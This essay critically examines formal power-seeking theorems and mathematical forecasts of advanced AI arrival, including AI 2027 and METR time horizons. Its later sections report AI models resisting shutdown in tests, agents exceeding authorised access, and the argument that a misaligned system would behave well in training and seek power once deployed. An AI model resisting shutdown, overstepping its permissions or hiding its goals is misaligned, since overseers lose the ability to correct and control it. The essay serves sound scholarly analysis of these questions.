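Philosophers often define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by asking how well an agent in state *s* could do on average across many reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *V** is the most reward that an agent starting in *s* can collect under it, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. An action seeks power in this sense if it leads to states where this average is higher.

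### Six ways to assign three rewards

Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to an end state called Off, or continue and then choose between two other end states, A and B. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there. The three end states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are no rewards along the way and the machine is patient, so only the end state matters.

| Off | A | B | Optimal first action |
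|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Continue |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Continue |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Continue |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Continuing is optimal in four of the six cases, and it also leads to more power. The power of Off is its average reward of 2. A machine that is still running can take the better of A and B, which is worth 3 in four cases and 2 in the other two, or about 2.67 on average.

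The proof works by swapping the rewards of Off and A in any row where shutting down is optimal, which makes continuing optimal. Each row where shutting down is optimal therefore has a partner where continuing is optimal. Continuing is also optimal in two more rows, where B has the highest reward.

Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result. They take any reward function and list every version of it made by shuffling its rewards among the states. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if it does better than the alternative in at least as many of these versions as it does worse. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because it allows a tie, but if the action leads to strictly more options of the right kind, a tie can't happen for every reward function.

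The imbalance grows with the number of end states a running machine can reach. If it can reach 99 instead of two, and each state has a different reward, continuing is optimal in 99% of the shuffles of the rewards. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man at a moment when moving left would kill the player. Other directions keep thousands of outcomes within reach, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

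### Why four in six is not a probability

The table counts ways of assigning rewards but doesn't describe how anyone would choose one. Suppose developers want a machine that shuts down on request, and their training makes Off the best end state 95% of the time. The other 5% is spread over the four rows that favour continuing. The machine then continues 5% of the time, and the theorem is still true, because continuing is optimal in four of the six rows. To get a 67% chance of continuing, one has to also assume that all six rows are equally likely.

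Turner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice, and they noted in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also wrote that their results cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and in most real tasks the agent lacks some information.

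Elsewhere the wording was less careful. The same discussion says that agents which maximise average reward would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction", on the grounds that few of its possible goals are compatible with human ones. This claim about an agent's likely behaviour follows from counting goals only if the agent's goal is something like a random draw. The step resembles what Romer called mathiness, because "most" has one meaning in the proof and a reader will probably give it another in the conclusion.

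### A random ghost and a one-way street

Some readers complained online that the theorems covered fewer situations than the paper implied. One example they gave was a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. The result that Turner and colleagues apply to Pac-Man requires that the player can reach particular lasting states with certainty. If a ghost moves at random, no player can be sure of reaching any particular final screen, so the result no longer applies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to satisfy. Still, a result that fails when one ghost becomes unpredictable is an odd basis for predictions about the real world, although its failure doesn't show that a player would stop avoiding ghosts.

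Another complaint was that optimal actions don't always tend to preserve power, because this depends on how the agent can move between states. On a one-way street with four parking spaces, for example, a car can stay where it is or drive on, but it can't go back. The spaces carry rewards of 1 to 4, which can be arranged in 24 ways. For a patient driver in the first space, the best space lies ahead in 18 of the 24, so most reward functions favour driving on. The driver's power is the average value of the best space still within reach. Driving on reduces it from 4 to 3.75, because the driver can't return to the first space.

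The example also supports Turner's side of the argument, because the scrapyard is the best space in only 6 of the 24 arrangements, so most drivers still avoid ending up in it. The theorem about where agents end up still holds, but the more striking claim that they seek power at each step does not. The paper includes a warning about this and an example in which seeking power would be a detour for most reward functions. The cleanest results apply at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes. The choice of whether to shut down is usually a fork of this kind, but many other decisions aren't.

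The complaint about presentation is harder to settle. Readers must absorb about 20 definitions, many built on earlier ones, before they can tell what the theorems cover, and critics doubted that many of the people who praised the paper had done this. Turner replied that he had hedged it more carefully than most work he could recall. He and his critics may both be right, since a caveat in a technical discussion section does little for someone who reads only the title. Eriksson's experiment with a meaningless equation suggests that mathematics can impress readers who don't check it, though the equations in Turner's paper are meaningful.

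### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the theorems. He still found the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

His reason was that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, but in actual reinforcement learning, a developer uses rewards during training to adjust the system's parameters, strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The finished system doesn't have to pursue reward. A model rewarded for clear explanations may just have learned habits that produce them. If so, a theorem about which policies maximise a reward function is of little use for predicting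 what training produces, even if someone knows the reward function exactly.

By then Turner had already tried to fix part of the problem. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They showed that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough. An agent is retargetable, roughly, if changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect its choices towards many different outcomes.

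Suppose the machine in the table picks the best end state 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It then continues 90% of the time in the four rows where Off isn't best, and 20% of the time in the other two. It is still more likely than not to continue in four of the six rows, so the original result didn't depend on perfect optimisation. But the result is a count over possible settings, and it doesn't show which setting a developer will end up with.

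Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a post arguing that there is too little evidence that future language models will pose an existential risk without someone directing them towards large-scale tasks. He still worried about misuse, concentrated power and people deliberately building agents. He also said that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly pictured AI systems as maximisers of reward. This is one researcher's testimony about one research programme, but it is unusually direct evidence that a tractable model can draw effort away from a more important question, in this case what training does.

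### Counting sheep

The philosopher David Thorstad set out five challenges to such theorems in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he raises three objections to the 2021 paper.

The first is premise shifting. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, which is the strongest. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

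This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophic risk. It is less fair to the paper, which says that its authors don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Avoiding shutdown could also be more dangerous than Thorstad's classification suggests. He treats it mainly as a reply to people who propose simply switching off a hostile system, but he grants that it would support the strongest claim if agents believed they had to disempower humanity to avoid being shut down.

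Thorstad's second objection is the Dreamland problem, in which the single Off state is replaced by a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. In the worked example, replacing Off with three such states would make five end states. The highest reward would fall in Dreamland in three-fifths of the arrangements, so "most" reward functions would now favour it, even though the machine is the same and only its inactive state has been described in more detail.

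Turner's supporters could accept that most agents would retire to Dreamland, but then the danger would be easy to remedy. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same and treat Dreamland like being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer matters. A modeller could try to count only the differences that matter to the agent, but those depend on the agent's goals, and the counting argument was supposed to work without any knowledge of those goals.

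Thorstad's third objection is that the shuffled reward functions have no influence on what an agent does. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped, but that doesn't make him likely to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements of values that favour a crime, but doesn't change his behaviour. That number would be informative only if he could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Whether an AI system could easily have ended up with different values depends on its training and its capacity to learn values, and the model includes neither.

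This criticism of the theorems seems right. But Thorstad also thinks that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data to learn reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a claim about what training produces, and it needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

### Choices that leave less to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, finds that instrumental rationality creates some biases even if an agent's desires are random. One is towards choices that leave less to chance. A coin toss between outcomes A and B is never better than whichever of the two the agent prefers, so an agent that can choose either outcome directly has no reason to toss the coin. Two others are towards preserving its present desires, as Bostrom had suggested, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

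These biases can conflict. Seeking power opens up more plans, so the best plan is more likely to be one that involves seeking power. But such plans also tend to be less predictable, which makes them less likely to be the best. Gallow wrote in an online discussion that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Gallow also disagrees with Turner about survival. Clark (2026) defends a version of the convergence argument in *The Veto Variable* and quotes Gallow's conclusion that "we should not give better than even odds" to an agent's choosing what promotes its own survival. The corresponding share in the worked example was four in six. Gallow and Turner both start from goals that favour no outcome in advance, and neither uses data on trained systems, so they must differ in how they set up the choice. A verbal argument that "most goals" favour survival would have hidden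 this disagreement. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that an agent that disempowered humanity might lose options because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the claim that power promotes a goal needs an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin examines two accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither can support the version of the argument that implies danger.

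### Bringing training into the model

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the omission of training more directly. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent has learned one of them. They consider a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

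In the worked example, suppose that training has taught the machine to prefer A to B but has never involved Off. Three of the six rows fit this training, and continuing is optimal in two of them, so the share is still two-thirds. Now suppose that developers also rewarded the machine for shutting down, more than for anything else. Only the last row fits, and the machine shuts down. The conclusion depends on what training leaves open. Asking about that is better than asking how many reward functions exist, and developers can influence the answer.

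The repair still has a gap, because inferring what an agent is "likely" to do from a set of compatible goals requires an assumption about which of those goals training tends to produce. As Clark observes, Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic rather than experimental, and replaces one idealisation with another. If training usually produces the simplest compatible goal, or the one closest to the examples that developers provided, counting the compatible goals could be badly misleading.

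Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a new, more general model. His agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its values are random in the sense that the model favours no outcome in advance and rules out only indifference to everything. He then compares four definitions of power.

On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every prospect the other does and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, though not certain to. If the extra prospects extend the agent's reach "in every direction", as more money might, it will almost surely choose more power, and will even accept a small enough risk to get it.

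Survival roughly fits the simple definition. A surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival only adds possibilities. This argument doesn't depend on how many states a modeller draws, so it is less vulnerable to Dreamland. But it assumes that doing nothing while alive has the same results as being destroyed, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. An agent that values obeying an order to shut down would distinguish between the two.

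Real choices seldom fit these definitions, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that without more information about an agent's values, no complete ranking by power can predict its choices. His proof compares two positions in a case with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, making the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

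| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which position has more power depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

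Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Nearly every agent in his model would find that attractive, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. In a world with many competing powers, like the present one, the result may predict little. He also points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

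Tarsney's paper is probably the most useful of the formal ones, because it shows what "grain of truth" the informal argument contains and where that argument stops being informative. But it doesn't estimate how likely any real system is to seek power, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of future AI systems will be close to random.

### Models that resist shutdown

In some tests in 2025 and 2026, AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and some agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. People who made the informal argument had warned about such behaviour. These cases are evidence that it isn't confined to science fiction, but they don't show that the theorems explain it.

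A model could resist shutdown because being switched off would stop it from finishing a task. This is the coffee robot's reason, so it would support the informal argument, at least for agents with that sort of task. But training that rewards finished tasks could also give a model a general habit of working around obstacles, whether the obstacle is a missing file or an off switch. The model may have received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Or it may be imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being shut down. None of these explanations requires that most possible goals favour staying on.

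Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing the test. If a model resists shutdown before its task is complete but not afterwards, it is probably protecting the task rather than its own survival. If one clear sentence telling it to allow shutdown removes the behaviour, confusion about instructions becomes a more likely explanation. In the theorems, the relevant variable is how many outcomes the model would lose by shutting down. If changing that number didn't affect the resistance, the behaviour would need another explanation.

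Cases where agents exceed their authorised scope are equally ambiguous. An agent that gains access to a computer it wasn't supposed to touch has acquired power in an ordinary sense. It may have done so because more access is useful for almost any goal, or because training rewarded success and didn't penalise that route. The second explanation concerns one set of rewards and how developers chose them, and counting shuffled rewards leaves that information out.

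Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned system would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour, as they do in training. Behaving well would earn it high reward and reinforce its underlying goals, and it would seek power more openly once deployed. This may be true, and it gives an account of training that the 2021 theorems lack. But if resistance is taken as evidence of hidden goals and cooperation as a way of hiding them, no result can count against the argument. The duty term in the voting equation had the same defect until researchers found a separate way to measure it. Fixing the defect here would require a way to identify a system's goals without relying on the behaviour they are meant to explain. Clark defends the convergence argument but calls it an open empirical question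 whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

Thorstad's own evidence about language models does no better on this test. He uses an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine itself as such a system. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it said no and gave moral reasons. He concludes the model understood that it shouldn't pursue the goal at all costs.

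The exchange makes one kind of accident look less likely, in which a system takes an instruction literally because it has no idea what people care about. It is weak evidence about anything else, because it was one short conversation with a leading question and the model only had to describe what it would do. Developers train models to refuse such suggestions, so a refusal could reflect good values or just a learned response to an obviously terrible proposal. A system with dangerous goals would also have reason to refuse, as Thorstad recognises when he discusses why such goals are hard to detect.

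He also argues that many known examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests it was supposed to open. The tests of 2025 and 2026 weaken this point because they involved far more capable language models. They don't refute his main claim, since interfering with a shutdown in a test falls far short of seeking permanent control over humanity.

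### More weight than the proof could bear

In places, the mathematics gave the claim more credibility than it deserved. Turner's thesis inferred what an agent would "very probably" do from a count of goals, and some people presented the theorems as formal confirmation of a central argument for AI risk. Thorstad suggests that theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. But nobody has measured how much the theorems changed anyone's mind, and many people already believed the informal argument before 2019. The effect on research is better documented, though mostly through Turner's own account of how he spent his time.

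The model left out how training selects goals, and readers who made the error of assuming that all goals are equally likely arrived at an alarming probability. They could have assumed, just as carelessly, that developers will get the goals they intend, and arrived at a reassuring one. It is too early to call the informal claim wrong, since the systems it mainly concerns don't exist. But the theorems gave much less support to a forecast about those systems than the papers' titles suggested.

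The formal work settled one question by showing that a tendency to avoid shutdown can arise from the structure of a choice, without any human-like drive. This refutes the objection that the whole idea rests on treating machines as people. It is what Dornhaus and Masel, writing about biology, call a proof of principle.

Formal modelling also made the argument much easier to criticise. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had stated exactly what they were counting. Having to define "more power" let Tarsney show that the phrase often has no definite meaning. When people argued only in words, they could move from "power is useful for most goals" to "most AI systems will seek power" without saying which goals training is likely to produce. Almost everyone in the dispute now agrees that the argument is missing this step, and supplying it will take experiments on how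 training shapes what systems do.

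## AI safety: mathematical forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

To estimate when dangerous AI systems might exist, forecasters often fit a curve to past progress and extend it into the future. This is a different kind of formal model from the theorems about power-seeking, which count possible goals and don't help anyone estimate a date. It is also easier to assess, because anyone can start checking the forecast within a year.

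### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The best-known forecasts of this kind start from a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

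METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then completes 82% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only about 71 minutes. The same system can therefore seem able to do more than a day's work or little more than an hour's, depending on how reliable it has to be.

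METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and mostly concern software, and a computer can score the answers. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so they worked more like new hires than experienced staff.

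### How the shape of the curve decides the date

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An early milestone, in March 2027, is the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of two models in the group's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system. Nobody knows how long that is, and two of the group's forecasters gave very different estimates. Eli Lifland put the necessary 80% horizon at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

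They also had to choose a shape for the curve. They gave about 45% weight to steady doubling, the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to slower growth.

A simplified example shows how much this choice matters. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (167 working hours) takes about 7.4 doublings. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

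$$T \times \frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

months. With *T* = 4 and *r* = 0.9, the wait is about 22 months. With steady doubling it is 4 × 7.4, or about 30 months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months until one-month tasks | Months until ten-year tasks | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 41 | 116 | Never |
| The same | 30 | 57 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 25 | 42 | 80 |
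| 10% shorter | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| 15% shorter | 19 | 24 | 27 |

The choice of shape makes a moderate difference to the date for one-month tasks and a very large one to the date for ten-year tasks. The last column follows from the formula alone. When *r* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only *T*/(1 − *r*) months, which is 40 months if *r* is 0.9. The starting horizon isn't in that expression, so the horizon would become infinite after 40 months even if today's systems could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

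### A physicist reads the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the write-up and the roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The write-up contained almost no equations, so he worked out the equation for the superexponential curve himself. He noticed the infinity and pointed out that, with the forecasters' central values, the equation gives a complex number for the horizon in 2030. He also found their reasons for the superexponential curve thin. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. That would make progress between releases look faster than it really is, which is a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

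The forecasters replied late in 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, arguing that an infinite horizon is less strange than it sounds because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people. A system that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has no upper limit on this measure. Kwa and colleagues had written the same. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point if such a system is ever built. The forecasters also say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as in the nanosecond example, should lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are.

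This is a reasonable defence of superexponential growth in general, but it doesn't support a 10% reduction per doubling starting in 2025. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog also doubted that the horizon has to become infinite, because a superhuman system only needs a horizon longer than anything a person could finish in a lifetime. Lifland's own estimates of how hard various jumps would be didn't fit the curve either. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, but 30% easier between weeks and years. He kept a single rate, now about 8%, because he found no better function that was comparably simple. The curve is therefore partly an idealisation, and the table shows how much depends on it.

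titotal's most consequential finding was a bug. The forecasters assumed that AI tools already made research 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the point halfway between, their code took the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Lifland had meant to apply the mean to the *gain* in speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5:

$$1+\sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

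titotal discovered that something was wrong by running the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 research had gone more slowly than it would have with no AI tools at all. Fixing this bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic. Once they had dealt with all the errors and weaknesses that the two had found, and made a few small changes of their own, the median with Lifland's values moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

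The forecasters say that corrections of this size are normal in a young field and that their model was still among the best available. Both claims may be true, but a reader in April 2025 had no way of knowing that the median forecast could move by more than two years without any new data about AI.

### Graphs, words and code

Other complaints concerned the presentation. The second model, which the forecasters preferred, began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. titotal found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would reach the required score, not this curve. At first he called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the charge after learning that a table listed the estimates. The forecasters say that the curve informed their estimates, and they have since clarified the text.

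The forecasters had also circulated a graph of past AI models lying along a steepening line, which many people took to be the model's forecast. It was a separate illustration with its own bug. The forecasters apologised and added real results from the model. They pointed out that the line rose faster during 2025 than their model's central path, so comparing new AI systems with it had understated the evidence for their view. Romer might have called this mathiness, since the graph was only loosely connected to the model. But because the code was public, one person working in his spare time could show that the connection was loose.

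titotal suspected that the combination of a gripping story and apparently rigorous research had made AI 2027 so popular. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Nobody seems to have tested whether the modelling made them more likely to believe it.

titotal's most general objection was that the data can't identify the right curve. METR had results for only 11 models at the time. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, the horizon is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. He then drew six curves that could each be defended with a plausible story. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder would arrive in anywhere from less than a year to about ten years, or never. The forecasters liked and agreed with this part of the critique. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* later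 took up the same problem.

*The Practical Value of Flawed Models* defends using imperfect models, although its author had been so suspicious of the superexponential curve that he set its probability to about zero when he ran the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes expects models to match past data too closely. This is a fair complaint with 11 data points, but if past data are too uncertain to count against a curve, they can't be used to support it either.

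titotal offered no rival forecast and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that nobody can avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about what lawyers will be doing in ten years, even if she never puts a number on it.

### How the forecasts have fared

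In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind AI 2027, compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. If everything continued at that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027.

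The 65% combines a low grade for how much AI speeds up coding with revenue that was ahead of the prediction. One of the forecasters said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a change of mind about how much AI had been helping in the first place.

The forecasters have also changed their estimate of the current doubling time. They started at 4.5 months, had raised it to 5.5–6 months by December 2025, when they released a new model with later dates overall, and had lowered it to 4–4.5 months by April 2026. In the worked example with steady doubling, reducing the doubling time from 5.75 months to 4.25 shortens the wait for one-month tasks from 42 months to 31. A few new measurements can therefore move the forecast date by more than the bug did.

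### The tasks run out

The model also inherits any errors in METR's measurements. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) examined how much those measurements depend on the analysis. METR had just corrected a mistaken term in its fitting procedure, which had made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It then tried other changes to the analysis, which had the largest effects on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested at that point.

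| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and allowing for errors in length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, counting more of the model's attempts as successes reduces its 50% horizon. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, METR's formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the estimated 80% horizon.

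All these changes have little effect on a forecast that assumes steady doubling. Lowering the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes about 1.2 doublings, which at four months each delays every later date by less than five months. The changes affect the shape of the curve more, because most of them lower the horizons of the newest models and leave older ones nearly unchanged. Part of the recent acceleration might therefore come from the method.

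METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. In May, METR added a warning to its published results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The forecasters need to know how quickly the horizon grows from days to years, and METR's tasks could no longer measure even the first part of that range.

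Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who sees systems improve quickly over the first range could easily mistake the uneven scale for accelerating progress.

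METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but are weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI 2027's horizon model has no variable for this kind of weakness.

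### Conflicting evidence from inside the companies

Two findings from November 2026 point in different directions. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports its estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of AI 2027. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

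In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks instead at how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of tasks it could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would suggest.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from an index of benchmark scores, while Naam is concerned with messy work that computers can't grade. A system could improve quickly on benchmarks and slowly at messy work. But if AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, it must already be useful in some messy work. Both sides have incomplete evidence, since METR's published report is heavily redacted and Naam has little data from Anthropic.

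### Did people do better without a model?

Mathematical forecasts can be compared with those of experts who use their own judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In spring 2026, their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The institute used a demanding definition: an AI system better than nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Its researchers say recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

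Other judgments erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a group that expected somewhat more AI progress in 2025 than occurred. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that her December 2024 predictions had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Zvi says that METR's staff had not expected the speed-up at Anthropic to be substantial, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

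This evidence doesn't establish that explicit models did worse. AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and the expert panel seems to have predicted progress that was too slow, but they answered different questions. A superhuman coder could arrive long before a system that outperforms nearly all professionals. Fitting a curve to benchmark results also can't settle how much benchmarks mean. Epoch AI notes that disagreement about this can lead people with similar expectations for benchmarks to disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

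AI 2027 also depended heavily on judgment. The forecasters had no data on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs, and little on how quickly doublings of that horizon get easier. When they published, Lifland's overall median was 2030, because he thought the factors missing from his models would mostly cause delays. With his own values, the simpler model gave August 2027 before the corrections and November 2029 after them, which is close to his original median. His judgment had partly offset the errors in his code, but the agreement is weak evidence that 2030 is right, since he supplied both the judgment and the numbers in the code.

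A purely intuitive forecaster couldn't have made an error like the bug, since it moved the date by nine months without anyone intending it. But a stranger could find, measure and correct it. The expert panel's forecast of 2050 may contain larger mistakes, but nobody can run an expert's intuition backwards to 2022 to see whether it gives an impossible answer. Macroeconomists' models could also be checked before 2008, although this didn't lead them to correct the omission of banks in time. Forecasters who prefer judgment could make their errors easier to find by recording what they expect to see next year if they are right about 2050.

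## AI safety: how theoretical and experimental work is judged

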